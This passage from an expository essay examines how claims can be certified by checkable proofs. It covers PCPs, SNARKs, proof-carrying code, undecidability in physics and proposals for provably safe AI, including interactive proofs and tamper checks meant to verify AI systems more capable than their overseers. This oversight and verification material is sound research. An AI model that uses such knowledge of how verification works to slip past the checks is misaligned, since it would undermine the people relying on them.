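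Babai and colleagues start from a local certificate much like those for networks. The prover writes down the history of the computation, one record per step, and sorts the records both by time and by when the machine last used the same memory location. Any error, such as reading a value that the machine never stored, then makes two records clash. Expressing the sorting itself as a colouring of a fixed network reduces the whole check to comparing the colours of neighbouring nodes. The prover then encodes the colouring with low-degree polynomials, so that a clash anywhere affects the table everywhere. If the original proof takes P steps, the prover needs about P^(1+ε) steps to write the encoded one, where ε can be as small as we like, but a smaller ε makes the checker slower.

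The method requires the input, the output and the description of the task to be in an error-correcting code themselves. Suppose the claim is that a design with a billion parts meets some standard, and the prover has a valid proof for a design that differs in one part. A checker that reads a few thousand places will almost certainly miss the difference. With encoding, even designs that differ in one part have very different tables. If a table has some errors but is close to a codeword, acceptance establishes the claim for the unique design that the codeword represents.

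Someone therefore has to encode the input honestly, which takes at least as long as reading it. This isn't a great burden for a design file, because the operators can run a standard encoding program once and then check any number of claims about the file.

Nobody can do this to a machine or a bridge. In a Hadamard table one altered bit changes half the entries, but one cracked weld in a million is still one cracked weld, and a small random sample will almost always miss it. An inspector would need an instrument that measures the sum, modulo 2, of the defects in an arbitrary half of the welds. Nature sometimes provides something similar. A leak at any joint of a sealed pipe lowers the pressure throughout, so one gauge can test every joint. But this works only for leaks, and engineers have no general way to make every defect of a structure show up everywhere. They can measure all the parts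 and encode the measurements, and then a PCP can confirm claims about the record. By that stage somebody has already inspected every part, and the claim is only as good as the instruments. (A PCP could also confirm that a computer ran a physical simulation correctly, which is a claim about a computation.)

### What succinct proofs cost

Blockchains, shared ledgers whose participants do not trust each other, are the main application of these ideas today. On Ethereum, for example, one computer can execute a batch of transactions and publish a short proof that it did so correctly, so the others do not have to execute them again. Engineers call such proofs SNARKs, for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge.

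Hash-based SNARKs, the kind most directly derived from PCPs, avoid sending the whole table. The prover publishes a short cryptographic hash that commits her to every entry, then reveals only the entries the verifier needs. In the Fiat–Shamir method, a further hash of everything the prover has committed to replaces the verifier's coin flips.

Both shortcuts weaken soundness. A PCP protects the verifier from a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas these systems protect her only from one who can neither break the hash function nor make an enormous number of attempts. This seems a real loss if the prover is an AI whose abilities nobody knows. The verifier avoids this loss if she can receive the whole table and then toss her own coins.

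The coins also have to come last, and programmers can get that wrong. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes this flaw in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Their programs did not always include the claim in the hash before computing the coins. An attacker could therefore learn the coins first, adjust the claim to suit them, and "prove" mathematically impossible statements without breaking any cryptography. The flaw was in the verifier program, which is part of the trusted base.

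In principle, the computing demands look manageable. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, aimed for an honest prover that runs in polynomial time and a verifier that needs little more time than it takes to read the input. In practice, provers seem to have become fast enough for Ethereum. George Kadianakis of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds research on the network, considers the question of speed answered, according to Brave New Coin's *ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*. He says the new question is whether the systems "can prove soundly enough". CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that by the end of 2026 the foundation wants proofs of at most 300 kilobytes with 128 bits of provable security, meaning roughly that an attacker should need 2^128 attempts. The foundation accepts 100 bits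 in the meantime.

### The proximity-gap conjectures

Many of these systems had not been proven as secure as claimed. They use Reed–Solomon codes, in which the prover treats the data as a polynomial of degree less than k and lists its values at n points in a table. The ratio ρ = k/n is the code's rate. The verifier samples entries to test whether the table is within distance δ of a codeword, meaning that at most a fraction δ of the entries differ. A larger δ lets the verifier read fewer entries, because any table it must reject then contains more errors.

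Mathematicians had proved such tests secure for δ up to 1 − √ρ. Many projects assumed they were secure almost up to 1 − ρ, the theoretical maximum. At a rate of ρ = 1/2, these limits are about 0.29 and 0.5. In a simplified count, each entry the verifier reads multiplies the error by about 0.71 under the proven limit and by 0.5 under the assumed one, so reducing the error to 2^−128 takes 256 entries under the proven limit and 128 under the assumed one.

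The assumption rests on conjectures about proximity gaps, which let a verifier test a single random combination, f + zg, instead of testing two tables f and g separately. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the combination is close to the code for sufficiently many values of z, then f and g are both close to it, up to some loss. The strongest conjectures were that this holds for distances up to 1 − ρ.

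In November 2025 several groups showed that it does not. Diamond and Gruen (2025), in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, found counterexamples among codes whose rates shrink towards zero. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three conjectures behind the widely used protocols FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, and proposed weaker versions. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimates that moving to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted increases proof size and checking time by 2 to 3 percent. Moving to parameters with a full security proof roughly doubles both. The prover's work hardly changes in either case, because it depends mainly on the length of the encoded table.

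In April 2026, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) gave a further counterexample in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, showing that the gaps fail at distance 1 − ρ − η for an η of order 1/log n. Positive results followed in September. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng showed how to find all the codewords within almost the maximum distance of a damaged table, and Jeronimo (2026) extended their technique to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. For any fixed margin γ below 1 − ρ and long enough codes over prime fields, at most n^C values of z are exceptions.

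These results are compatible because the theorem keeps the margin fixed as the code gets longer, while the margin shrinks in the counterexample. But engineers cannot yet use the theorem to choose safe parameters. It bounds the error by n^C/q, where n is the number of entries in the table, q is the number of elements in the field, and the constant C depends on the margin. For a table of 2^20 entries over a field of about 2^128 elements, this bound is below 1 only if C is below 6.4, and Jeronimo claims no practical values for the constants.

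AI tools helped with both September proofs. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, found the two papers so dense that they needed long conversations with Claude to understand them, and then wrote a simpler account themselves. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the goals of the prize effort that led to these results. The effort also includes a public contest in which entrants use AI agents to raise the proven security of one code towards 128 bits, and Lean checks every submission (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026). The contest announcement, which predates the September proofs, acknowledges that deployed systems have their full 128-bit security only if the conjectures are true.

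The PCP theorem does not depend on this dispute, which is about how few entries a verifier can safely read. The verifier can always increase security by reading more entries.

### Interactive proofs of AI safety

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes using this family of methods on AI systems far more capable than their verifiers. In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover over several rounds. For example, a colour-blind verifier can confirm that two wallets have different colours. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who sees no difference is right half the time, so the chance of passing k rounds by guessing is 1/2^k. The verifier learns something she cannot perceive herself, as people would need to do with a superhuman AI. Carlson also proposes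 asking the AI for PCPs when the description of its behaviour becomes too long to read.

Carlson's list of requirements for the proposal begins with a definite property to prove, a method for proving it, and a representation of the property that the method can use. The AI's control system must also belong to a class that allows reliable proofs. Carlson acknowledges that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient".

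One part of the scheme works well for detecting tampering with an AI's control program. Carlson represents the program and a stored reference copy as polynomials, then compares the polynomials' values at random points. For a restricted type of program, any difference in what the two compute is very likely to show up, because different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points. This certifies that the program behaves like the reference copy, but not that the reference copy is safe.

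Carlson also suggests testing a random sample of an AI's possible behaviours, with an error as low as 2^−100 per test. That figure bounds only the chance of misjudging a behaviour that is tested, so the sample could still miss a single catastrophic behaviour among billions. The prover of a PCP encodes the proof so that one error affects the rest of it, but the AI has not encoded its behaviours this way.

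Carlson's worked example, a robot whose control system is a tree of decisions, shows most plainly how hard it is to state the property. Each type of step has a prime number, and multiplying the primes along a path gives a number for the behaviour. The path to the step "Is task ethical?", whose prime is 31, has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Anyone can verify that 31 divides 558, and therefore that the robot reaches the step where it asks whether its task is ethical, but the arithmetic would be the same if the robot always answered yes.

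## Proof-carrying code

In proof-carrying code, the party at risk from a bad program writes the specification before anyone supplies the program. Necula and Lee proposed the technique for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Users sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it runs faster there. But a faulty program in the kernel can overwrite other programs' data. A digital signature would identify where the program came from but not show that it is safe, so Necula and Lee ask the program's author for a proof that it meets the specification.

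The exchange has five steps:

1. The host, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition (what the host guarantees when it starts the program), a set of proof rules, and a program called a verification-condition generator.
2. The producer writes the machine code and annotates each loop with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.
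3. The producer runs the generator, which turns the annotated code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof of it and sends the code, annotations and proof together.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, so the producer cannot substitute an easier formula.
5. A small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a published rule. If every step passes, the host can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

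The generator works backwards from the last instruction, one instruction at a time. For an instruction that reads memory, it adds the condition that the program may read that address. For a branch, it adds one condition for each path. Necula and Lee's first example is a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to a number in a table if the tag beside it is not zero. The generator produces three conditions: the program may read the number, it may read the tag, and it may write the number whenever the tag is not zero. The host's precondition guarantees all three, and the checker confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

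If someone alters the code in transit, the host's generator will normally produce a different formula, which the old proof does not match. An altered program passes only if the proof still matches, in which case the program also obeys the policy.

### A loop that sums an array

Suppose the host holds an array of n numbers, a[0] to a[n−1], and a producer offers this program to add them up:

1. Set s and i to 0.
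2. If i is not less than n, stop and return s.
3. Add a[i] to s.
4. Add 1 to i and go back to line 2.

The host's policy lets the program read a[0] to a[n−1] and no other memory, and requires i = n when the program stops. The precondition is that n is a whole number, zero or more. The producer annotates line 2 with the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which leaves three conditions to prove:

- Start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
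- Step: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then a[i] is one of the permitted entries, and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.
- End: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i is not less than n, then i = n.

Each condition takes a line of arithmetic, and together they rule out a forbidden read in every run. The step condition ensures that line 3 stays within the array whenever the invariant holds at line 2. If the invariant ever failed there, there would be a first failure. The start condition rules out a failure on the first visit to line 2. A first failure on a later visit is also impossible, because the invariant would have held on the previous visit and the step condition would carry it over to the next. The argument is much like the one about the smallest number in the ring without a landmark.

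The proof is the same length for ten numbers as for a billion, and it does not depend on their values. Suppose the producer makes a common mistake and writes "if i is not less than or equal to n" in line 2. The step condition then requires a[i] to be a permitted entry even when i = n, but a[n] is not one. Another invariant would not help, because the program does read a[n], and the rules allow no proof that it does not.

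In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula applies the same method to a loop that sums a list. His invariant is only that one register holds a list and another an integer. Simple rules are enough to find invariants of this type, but loop invariants in general are hard to find.

### What the proof covers

A valid proof establishes that the program obeys the published policy on the machine the policy describes, provided the host meets the precondition. The policy may not cover everything the host wants. If line 3 subtracted a[i] instead of adding it, the same proof would pass and the answer would be wrong. The host can prevent this by also requiring s to equal a[0] + … + a[n−1] at the end. The producer then has to add "s is the sum of the first i numbers" to the invariant, and the step condition fails for the program that subtracts.

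If line 4 left i unchanged, the program would read a[0] forever whenever the array had any entries, yet it would still pass the check, because the end condition applies only to runs that stop. To prove that the program stops, the producer needs a quantity, such as n − i here, that falls on every iteration and cannot fall below zero, like the distances in a spanning tree.

Necula and Lee left the processor's cache, pipeline, timing and interrupts out of their machine model because a complete description would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. A program could therefore leak secret data through its running time without violating the policy. The proof also does not cover the effects of the program's output outside the computer.

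### The packet-filter experiments

A packet filter is a small program that scans incoming network packets and selects which ones to pass to a user's application. Necula and Lee wrote four of them in assembly language for a 175-megahertz DEC Alpha workstation. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so every filter was sure to finish.

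| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

(The sizes include a table that the checker uses to reconstruct the proof.) The proofs were about three times as long as the code.

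Necula and Lee then compared the proof-carrying filters with three other ways of keeping the kernel safe, using 200,000 recorded packets. The Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. According to Necula, they were also about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3.

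The code runs faster, but the host must first spend time checking the proof. For the TCP filter, the time saved exceeded the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried 1,000 packets a second, so this took about one second and half a minute, respectively.

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula and Lee called their theorem prover "admittedly a toy", and it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. Proofs for code with loops were harder to generate. The checker took only 3.6 milliseconds to check the proof for a 39-instruction checksum routine, but Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

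A producer who cannot find a proof can change the program instead. For example, the program can check that an index is within bounds just before using it, which makes it easy to prove that the read is safe but slows the program somewhat. This is a small example of choosing a design because a certificate can show that it is safe.

### Shrinking the trusted base

Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the generator, which produced the formula to be proved. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that in one later system the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C. If a bug made the generator produce the wrong formula, the checker would still accept a valid proof of it.

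In Appel's version, the host replaces the generator with definitions, written in a general-purpose logic, of how each machine instruction changes the registers and memory. The safety policy removes the forbidden steps, so that an instruction to read a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer has to prove everything else from these definitions, including any general rules for reasoning about programs. The producer can therefore use a method of argument that the host has never seen, and the host does not have to trust the method. This would be useful if the producer were an AI with methods of its own.

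Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built such a system for Sparc processors, with a trusted base of 2,668 lines:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Program that reads and checks proofs | 803 |

For comparison, *JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang 2002) reports trusted bases of 36,000 to 229,000 lines in Java virtual machines, which also run code from untrusted sources. Early web browsers that ran Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the largest of these virtual machines would have about 76 such bugs and the Sparc system about one. These estimates are rough because the rate comes from a different kind of program.

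The checker is small enough for people to examine in unusual detail. Appel and colleagues avoided library functions, which often have bugs. They also considered that an attacker might have written the C compiler to insert a back door into the checker. The compiled checker has about 3,900 machine instructions, so someone could read them all and compare them with the C program, though the work would be tedious.

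Small checkers can handle very large proofs. Appel and colleagues' checker processed a proof of 287,285 lines in 9.4 seconds on a one-gigahertz PC.

More than half of the trusted base describes the processor. If the description omits an instruction, the host rejects programs that use it, which is inconvenient but safe. If it describes an instruction incorrectly, the host may accept a program that does something forbidden on the real chip. A second, independent checker would not catch this, because it would start from the same description. Appel and colleagues suggest turning the description into a simulator and comparing its behaviour with that of a real Sparc, though such experiments could miss a discrepancy.

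### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do some of the work that Necula and Lee did by hand. Benchmarks measure this by running the AI's answer through a proof checker or program verifier, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) surveys several of them. In DafnyBench, the AI fills in missing annotations in programs written in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) goes further by having the AI write verified programs in Dafny, Lean or Rust, with Verus as the verifier for Rust. In VERINA, the AI writes the code, the proof and the specification.

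OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents AI-generated results on ten long-standing open problems. In a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says the model then formalised every argument in Lean. The company also claims a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If so, putting the proof into machine-checkable form took much less time than finding it.

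On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI plans to add more.

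Anyone can check the logic of these results by running Lean's kernel on the published files, without having to trust OpenAI. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and Lean does not show whether a result is new or important.

The other 58 percent are ordinary manuscripts, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, Mint reports. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the panel has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers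 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

It is hard to tell how much of this ability would carry over to certificates for designs. A mathematician can often state a new theorem in a few lines using existing Lean definitions. Appel and colleagues needed 1,465 lines to describe one processor, which engineers had built to a written standard.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If the result has a Lean proof, he can at least find out whether it is true.

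## Writing a physical claim in a checkable form

Network labels, PCPs and proof-carrying code look quite different, but all of them need the same five things:

- An exact statement. "The number of nodes is even" has one meaning, whereas "the machine is safe" could have many.
- A finite formal object. Someone can write down the whole network, set of equations or program in symbols.
- Local rules that add up. A proof shows that if every small check passes, the global claim is true.
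- True readings of the input. Nodes have to detect their own links, and operators have to encode the design they actually intend to use.
- A feasible prover. Somebody must be able to produce the certificate with the time and computers available, which rules out the Hadamard proof for even 17 unknowns.

Physics seems most promising on the local rules, so the most direct way to certify a physical claim starts from them.

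### A record of every atom

No influence travels faster than light, so what happens in a small region over a short time depends only on that region and its immediate surroundings. Computation is similarly local. The Cook–Levin theorem turns any claim in NP into a list of small constraints. It does this by treating a computation as a table with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above. If every small block of the table follows the machine's rules, the whole table is a true record of the run.

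A prover could write the history of a piece of matter in the same way. Each row would list the position and velocity of every atom one femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) after the previous row, a common time step in molecular simulations. To check one atom, the verifier computes the force on it from the atoms nearby and confirms its entry in the next row. Electrical forces also act over long distances, so the prover can list the electric field too, which lets the verifier check the field at each place against the charges beside it.

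A cubic micrometre of water, about the volume of a bacterium, contains about 10^11 atoms. A millisecond has 10^12 femtoseconds, so a one-millisecond record with one entry per atom per femtosecond has about 10^23 entries. The rough estimates below assume 24 bytes per entry, a thousand arithmetic operations to compute each one, and a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second.

| Task | Amount | Time |
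|---|---|---|
| Store the record | 240 billion disks of ten terabytes | – |
| Compute the record | 10^26 operations | 3 years |
| Encode it for a succinct proof | 4 × 10^28 operations | 1,300 years |

The last row uses the P^(1+ε) estimate of Babai and colleagues with ε = 0.1 and ignores constant factors. A cubic centimetre over one second would take 10^15 times as long to compute.

With a succinct proof, the verifier reads perhaps a few thousand places in the proof instead of 10^23 entries. The prover still has to compute the whole history and then encode it.

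The proof also does not show that the first row is correct. That row would fit on a single disk, but no instrument can measure the position and velocity of every atom in a cubic micrometre of water. The proof does not show that the encoded condition captures safety either. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its proposal to attach succinct proofs to the actions of AI systems.

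The rules in the checks are approximate, too. Suppose each step may differ from the true law by one part in four billion, about the precision of a 32-bit number. Over 10^12 steps, these errors could add up to more than 200 times the size of the quantity being computed. In many systems, errors grow much faster than this.

### One history and every history

Even a perfect record would cover only one starting state in one environment. The operators want to know about every possible starting state and environment. If each atom could start in just two positions, there would be 2^100,000,000,000 starting states, a number with about 30 billion digits.

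"Some run of this machine ends in an explosion" is an existential (Σ₁) claim, so a record of one such run proves it. "No run of this machine ends in an explosion" is a universal (Π₁) claim. A record of a harmless run is consistent with it but rules out an explosion only in that run.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that safety is a universal claim, whereas "there is a proof of safety" is an existential one. Supplying a proof therefore turns a claim that nobody could check case by case into one that a small program can check. But as with claims that a program runs forever, any given formal system leaves some true safety claims without a proof. It also notes that trusting the checker involves a universal claim, namely that the checker will not accept a bad proof, whatever input it is given.

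A proof about a system that changes over time usually needs an invariant, like the one for the loop that summed an array. For example, suppose that in a row of a thousand cells, each cell's temperature at every step becomes the average of its own and its two neighbours' old temperatures. The end cells touch walls, whose temperatures may vary in any way between 0 and 100 degrees. The claim is that no cell ever gets hotter than 100 degrees.

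The invariant is that every cell is between 0 and 100 degrees. Each step sets a cell to the average of three temperatures, and the average of three numbers in that range is also in the range, so every step preserves the invariant. This argument covers all starting patterns and wall temperatures in the range, for any length of time. A record of a million steps would have a billion entries and cover only one starting pattern and one history of wall temperatures.

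But small disturbances can break this invariant. If each step may add an error of 0.01 degrees, a cell at 100 degrees can go to 100.01, then 100.02, and so on. Suppose the designer adds cooling that moves every cell one percent of the way towards 20 degrees after each averaging. A cell at 100 degrees then loses 0.8 degrees per step, far more than the error can add, so the invariant holds again.

If a system cannot leave a set of states, even with errors of size ε at every step, *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) treats that set as a witness, or certificate, that the system never reaches any state outside it. Engineers often describe such sets with Lyapunov or barrier functions.

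### Physical systems that compute

Some questions about the future of certain physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no method answers them correctly in every case. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed this for a single particle bouncing between mirrors. The particle acts as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

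Each time the particle crosses a certain plane, the digits of its position encode the contents of the tape. Curved mirrors stretch the pattern of possible positions in one direction and squeeze it in the other, which shifts the digits much as multiplying by ten moves a decimal point. A finite number of mirrors can carry out all the machine's rules. The particle enters a particular region if and only if the machine halts, so no method can decide for every starting point whether the particle will enter that region.

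Moore distinguishes this from ordinary chaos. In his standard example of a chaotic system, predicting t steps ahead takes about t digits of the starting position, but anyone who has those digits can look up the answer. With the particle, even exact knowledge of the start is not enough. In general, one can only simulate the system and wait, and if nothing has happened after a very long time, something still might.

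*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) shows that a question physicists ask about real materials is undecidable in general. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest-energy state and the next state up. Some materials keep a gap however large they grow, while in others it closes. No method can tell in every case, from the interactions between particles, which will happen. The proof uses interactions designed so that the lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer and the gap depends on whether the computer halts. For some of these imaginary materials, the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

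*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) considers a proposed lowest-energy state for an infinite chain of particles. The proposal can be tested by checking whether any change within a finite stretch of the chain would lower the energy. A wrong proposal will fail this test on some finite stretch, but passing it on a finite stretch never confirms that a proposal is right, and no computation can determine in advance how long a stretch would be enough.

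Bounds on the size of the gap are one-sided in the same way. Xu and colleagues give an algorithm that produces arbitrarily tight upper bounds, given enough computing time. For example, they certify that the gap of the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied model of a magnet, is at most 0.94 times the strength of its interactions. But no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that converge to the true value, because a lower bound is the universal claim that every possible excitation takes at least that much energy.

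Fluids can also compute, at least in theory. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) constructed steady flows in which the path of a drifting speck can simulate any computation, so whether the speck ever reaches a certain region is undecidable. The flows satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations at any viscosity. Related earlier work covered frictionless fluids, and some of those flows are in ordinary Euclidean space (*What does it mean for a system to compute?*, 2025).

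Dyhr and colleagues construct their flows in curved spaces rather than ordinary space, and they change the distances in those spaces, generally by a large amount, to suit the flow. They choose the flows so that the viscous term is zero, so viscosity does not disturb the computation. It is not yet known whether a viscous flow that changes over time can compute in this way.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine (2025) that examples of undecidability in physics "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". These limitations seem less serious for an actual device, because the constructions need something unlimited, such as infinite precision, an infinite chain or endless time. If the position of Moore's particle within one centimetre matters only down to the width of an atom, each coordinate holds about 27 binary digits. A machine with so little memory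 must eventually either halt or repeat an earlier state, and if it repeats one, it will never halt. Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived", though he thinks three bodies moving under gravity could plausibly be as complex.

Undecidability can also be fragile. A later version of the spectral-gap proof uses a one-dimensional chain, which special marker particles divide into segments. A segment of length w brings an energy bonus of at most about 2^(−2^w) in suitable units. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a tiny energy penalty ε for each marker. In long segments the penalty outweighs the bonus, so whether the computer would halt later no longer affects the gap, and a finite calculation can determine whether the chain has one. A penalty of only 10^−30 outweighs the bonus in every segment of seven or more particles.

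Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not know whether the two-dimensional proof is equally fragile. It relies on a rigid tiling pattern instead of one finely tuned energy, and a comparably simple disturbance seems unlikely to break it.

A result by Martin Fränzle, described in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), gives a more general reason to expect errors to help. He calls a system robust if it is either unsafe, or safe even with errors of some size ε at every step. Safety is decidable for robust systems in a bounded region. Roughly, one computer simulates the system in search of a disaster, while another looks for an invariant that tolerates errors of size 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8, and so on. If the system is robust, one of the two searches must eventually succeed.

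This depends on how we define errors. The survey also reports that Henzinger and Raskin defined them differently, by disturbing whole trajectories, and found that major questions about systems that mix continuous motion with digital control remained undecidable.

Decidable questions may still take far too long to answer. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers systems robust enough that moderate precision is sufficient. A computer with a moderate amount of memory can then decide whether one state leads to another. But this problem is as hard as any that can be solved with that much memory, and every known method for the hardest such problems can take exponential time. For finite devices, then, computing time seems a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

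### Quantum proofs

A list of positions and velocities leaves out quantum mechanics. An exact quantum description of n particles with two possible states each takes 2^n numbers, so 300 particles would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A prover might avoid writing all these numbers by handing over a quantum state as the proof. The claims that have efficiently checkable quantum proofs form a class called QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. The quantum PCP conjecture is that every claim in QMA also has a quantum proof that a verifier can check by measuring a constant number of qubits, the quantum version of bits. The conjecture has been open for more than two decades (Sun and Vidick, 2026, *Probabilistically Checking Quantum Proofs, with Interaction*).

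*Circuit lower bounds for low-energy states of quantum code Hamiltonians* (2020) states the conjecture as a claim about physical systems whose energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles. The claim is that deciding whether such a system's lowest possible energy is below a or above b is as hard as any problem in QMA, even when the gap between a and b is a fixed fraction of the system's total energy scale.

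The difficulty comes from entanglement, which can store information in a whole system without storing it in any of the parts. For example, a hundred qubits can be in an equal combination of "all 0" and "all 1", with either a plus or a minus sign between the two. The sign makes these different states, but nobody can tell them apart by examining only 99 of the qubits. This problem is harder than that of the two rings of six nodes, where the prover could add labels that revealed the difference to neighbours. Classical PCPs usually store each part of the original proof in many places and compare the copies, but no one can copy an unknown quantum state.

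The 2013 survey *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* found no consensus on whether the conjecture is true. Anshu, Breuckmann and Nirkhe later proved one of its consequences in *NLTS Hamiltonians from good quantum codes* (2022). They showed that in some systems with local interactions, every low-energy state is too entangled for any fixed-depth quantum circuit to prepare.

In *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness*, Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang (2026) got around the ban on copying by spreading the quantum proof among many parties, who jointly compute which of the original constraints it violates. The parties then copy only this list of violations, which is classical information. So far, the researchers have shown that if the claim is false, every state violates a substantial fraction of the new constraints, but the violations could be very slight. Dinur's proof of the classical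 theorem also repeatedly combines one PCP with another, and nobody knows how to do that with quantum proofs.

Sun and Vidick do without the conjecture by letting the verifier exchange several rounds of messages with the prover. The total number of qubits the verifier reads grows only as a power of the logarithm of the claim's length. The protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier needs her own quantum computer.

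The conjecture matters most for designs that depend on entanglement among large numbers of particles. Engines and bridges do not depend on such entanglement, so engineers can describe them with a classical approximation and certify claims about that approximation.

### Choosing designs that have certificates

The undecidability theorems rule out a method that works for every system, but a designer needs only one system that does the job and has a certificate. Necula and Lee, for example, banned backward jumps in packet filters. The cooling in the row of cells similarly changed the design so that a simple invariant would hold. Engineers can also limit a machine's fuel, or separate its parts so that they affect each other only through a few known connections.

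*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a version of this reply for AI systems. It argues that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, and recommends that each behaviour come with its own proof. But if the proof has to be in the same formal system, the behaviours the system could not certify still have no proof, so the verifier has to reject them.

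An AI could do much of the search for suitable designs. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), suggest that a powerful AI should discover the proof, while people need to understand only the specification and a verifier that may be just a few hundred lines long. They accept that nobody knows how to specify "don't harm humans", but expect large benefits from properties that are easier to specify, such as those in cybersecurity. The AI could discard millions of working designs that lack a short proof of safety and present one that has such a proof.

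Nobody has shown that a design powerful enough for a pivotal act would have a certificate. The features that make a design easy to certify, such as limited fuel and few connections to its surroundings, also restrict what it can do. This objection is weaker for a device with one narrow task than for one that must respond to whatever it encounters.

Designers also cannot choose the environment as they choose the device. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should also overestimate the range of what could happen. A certificate that covers every behaviour in such a model also covers the real behaviour, provided the model includes it.

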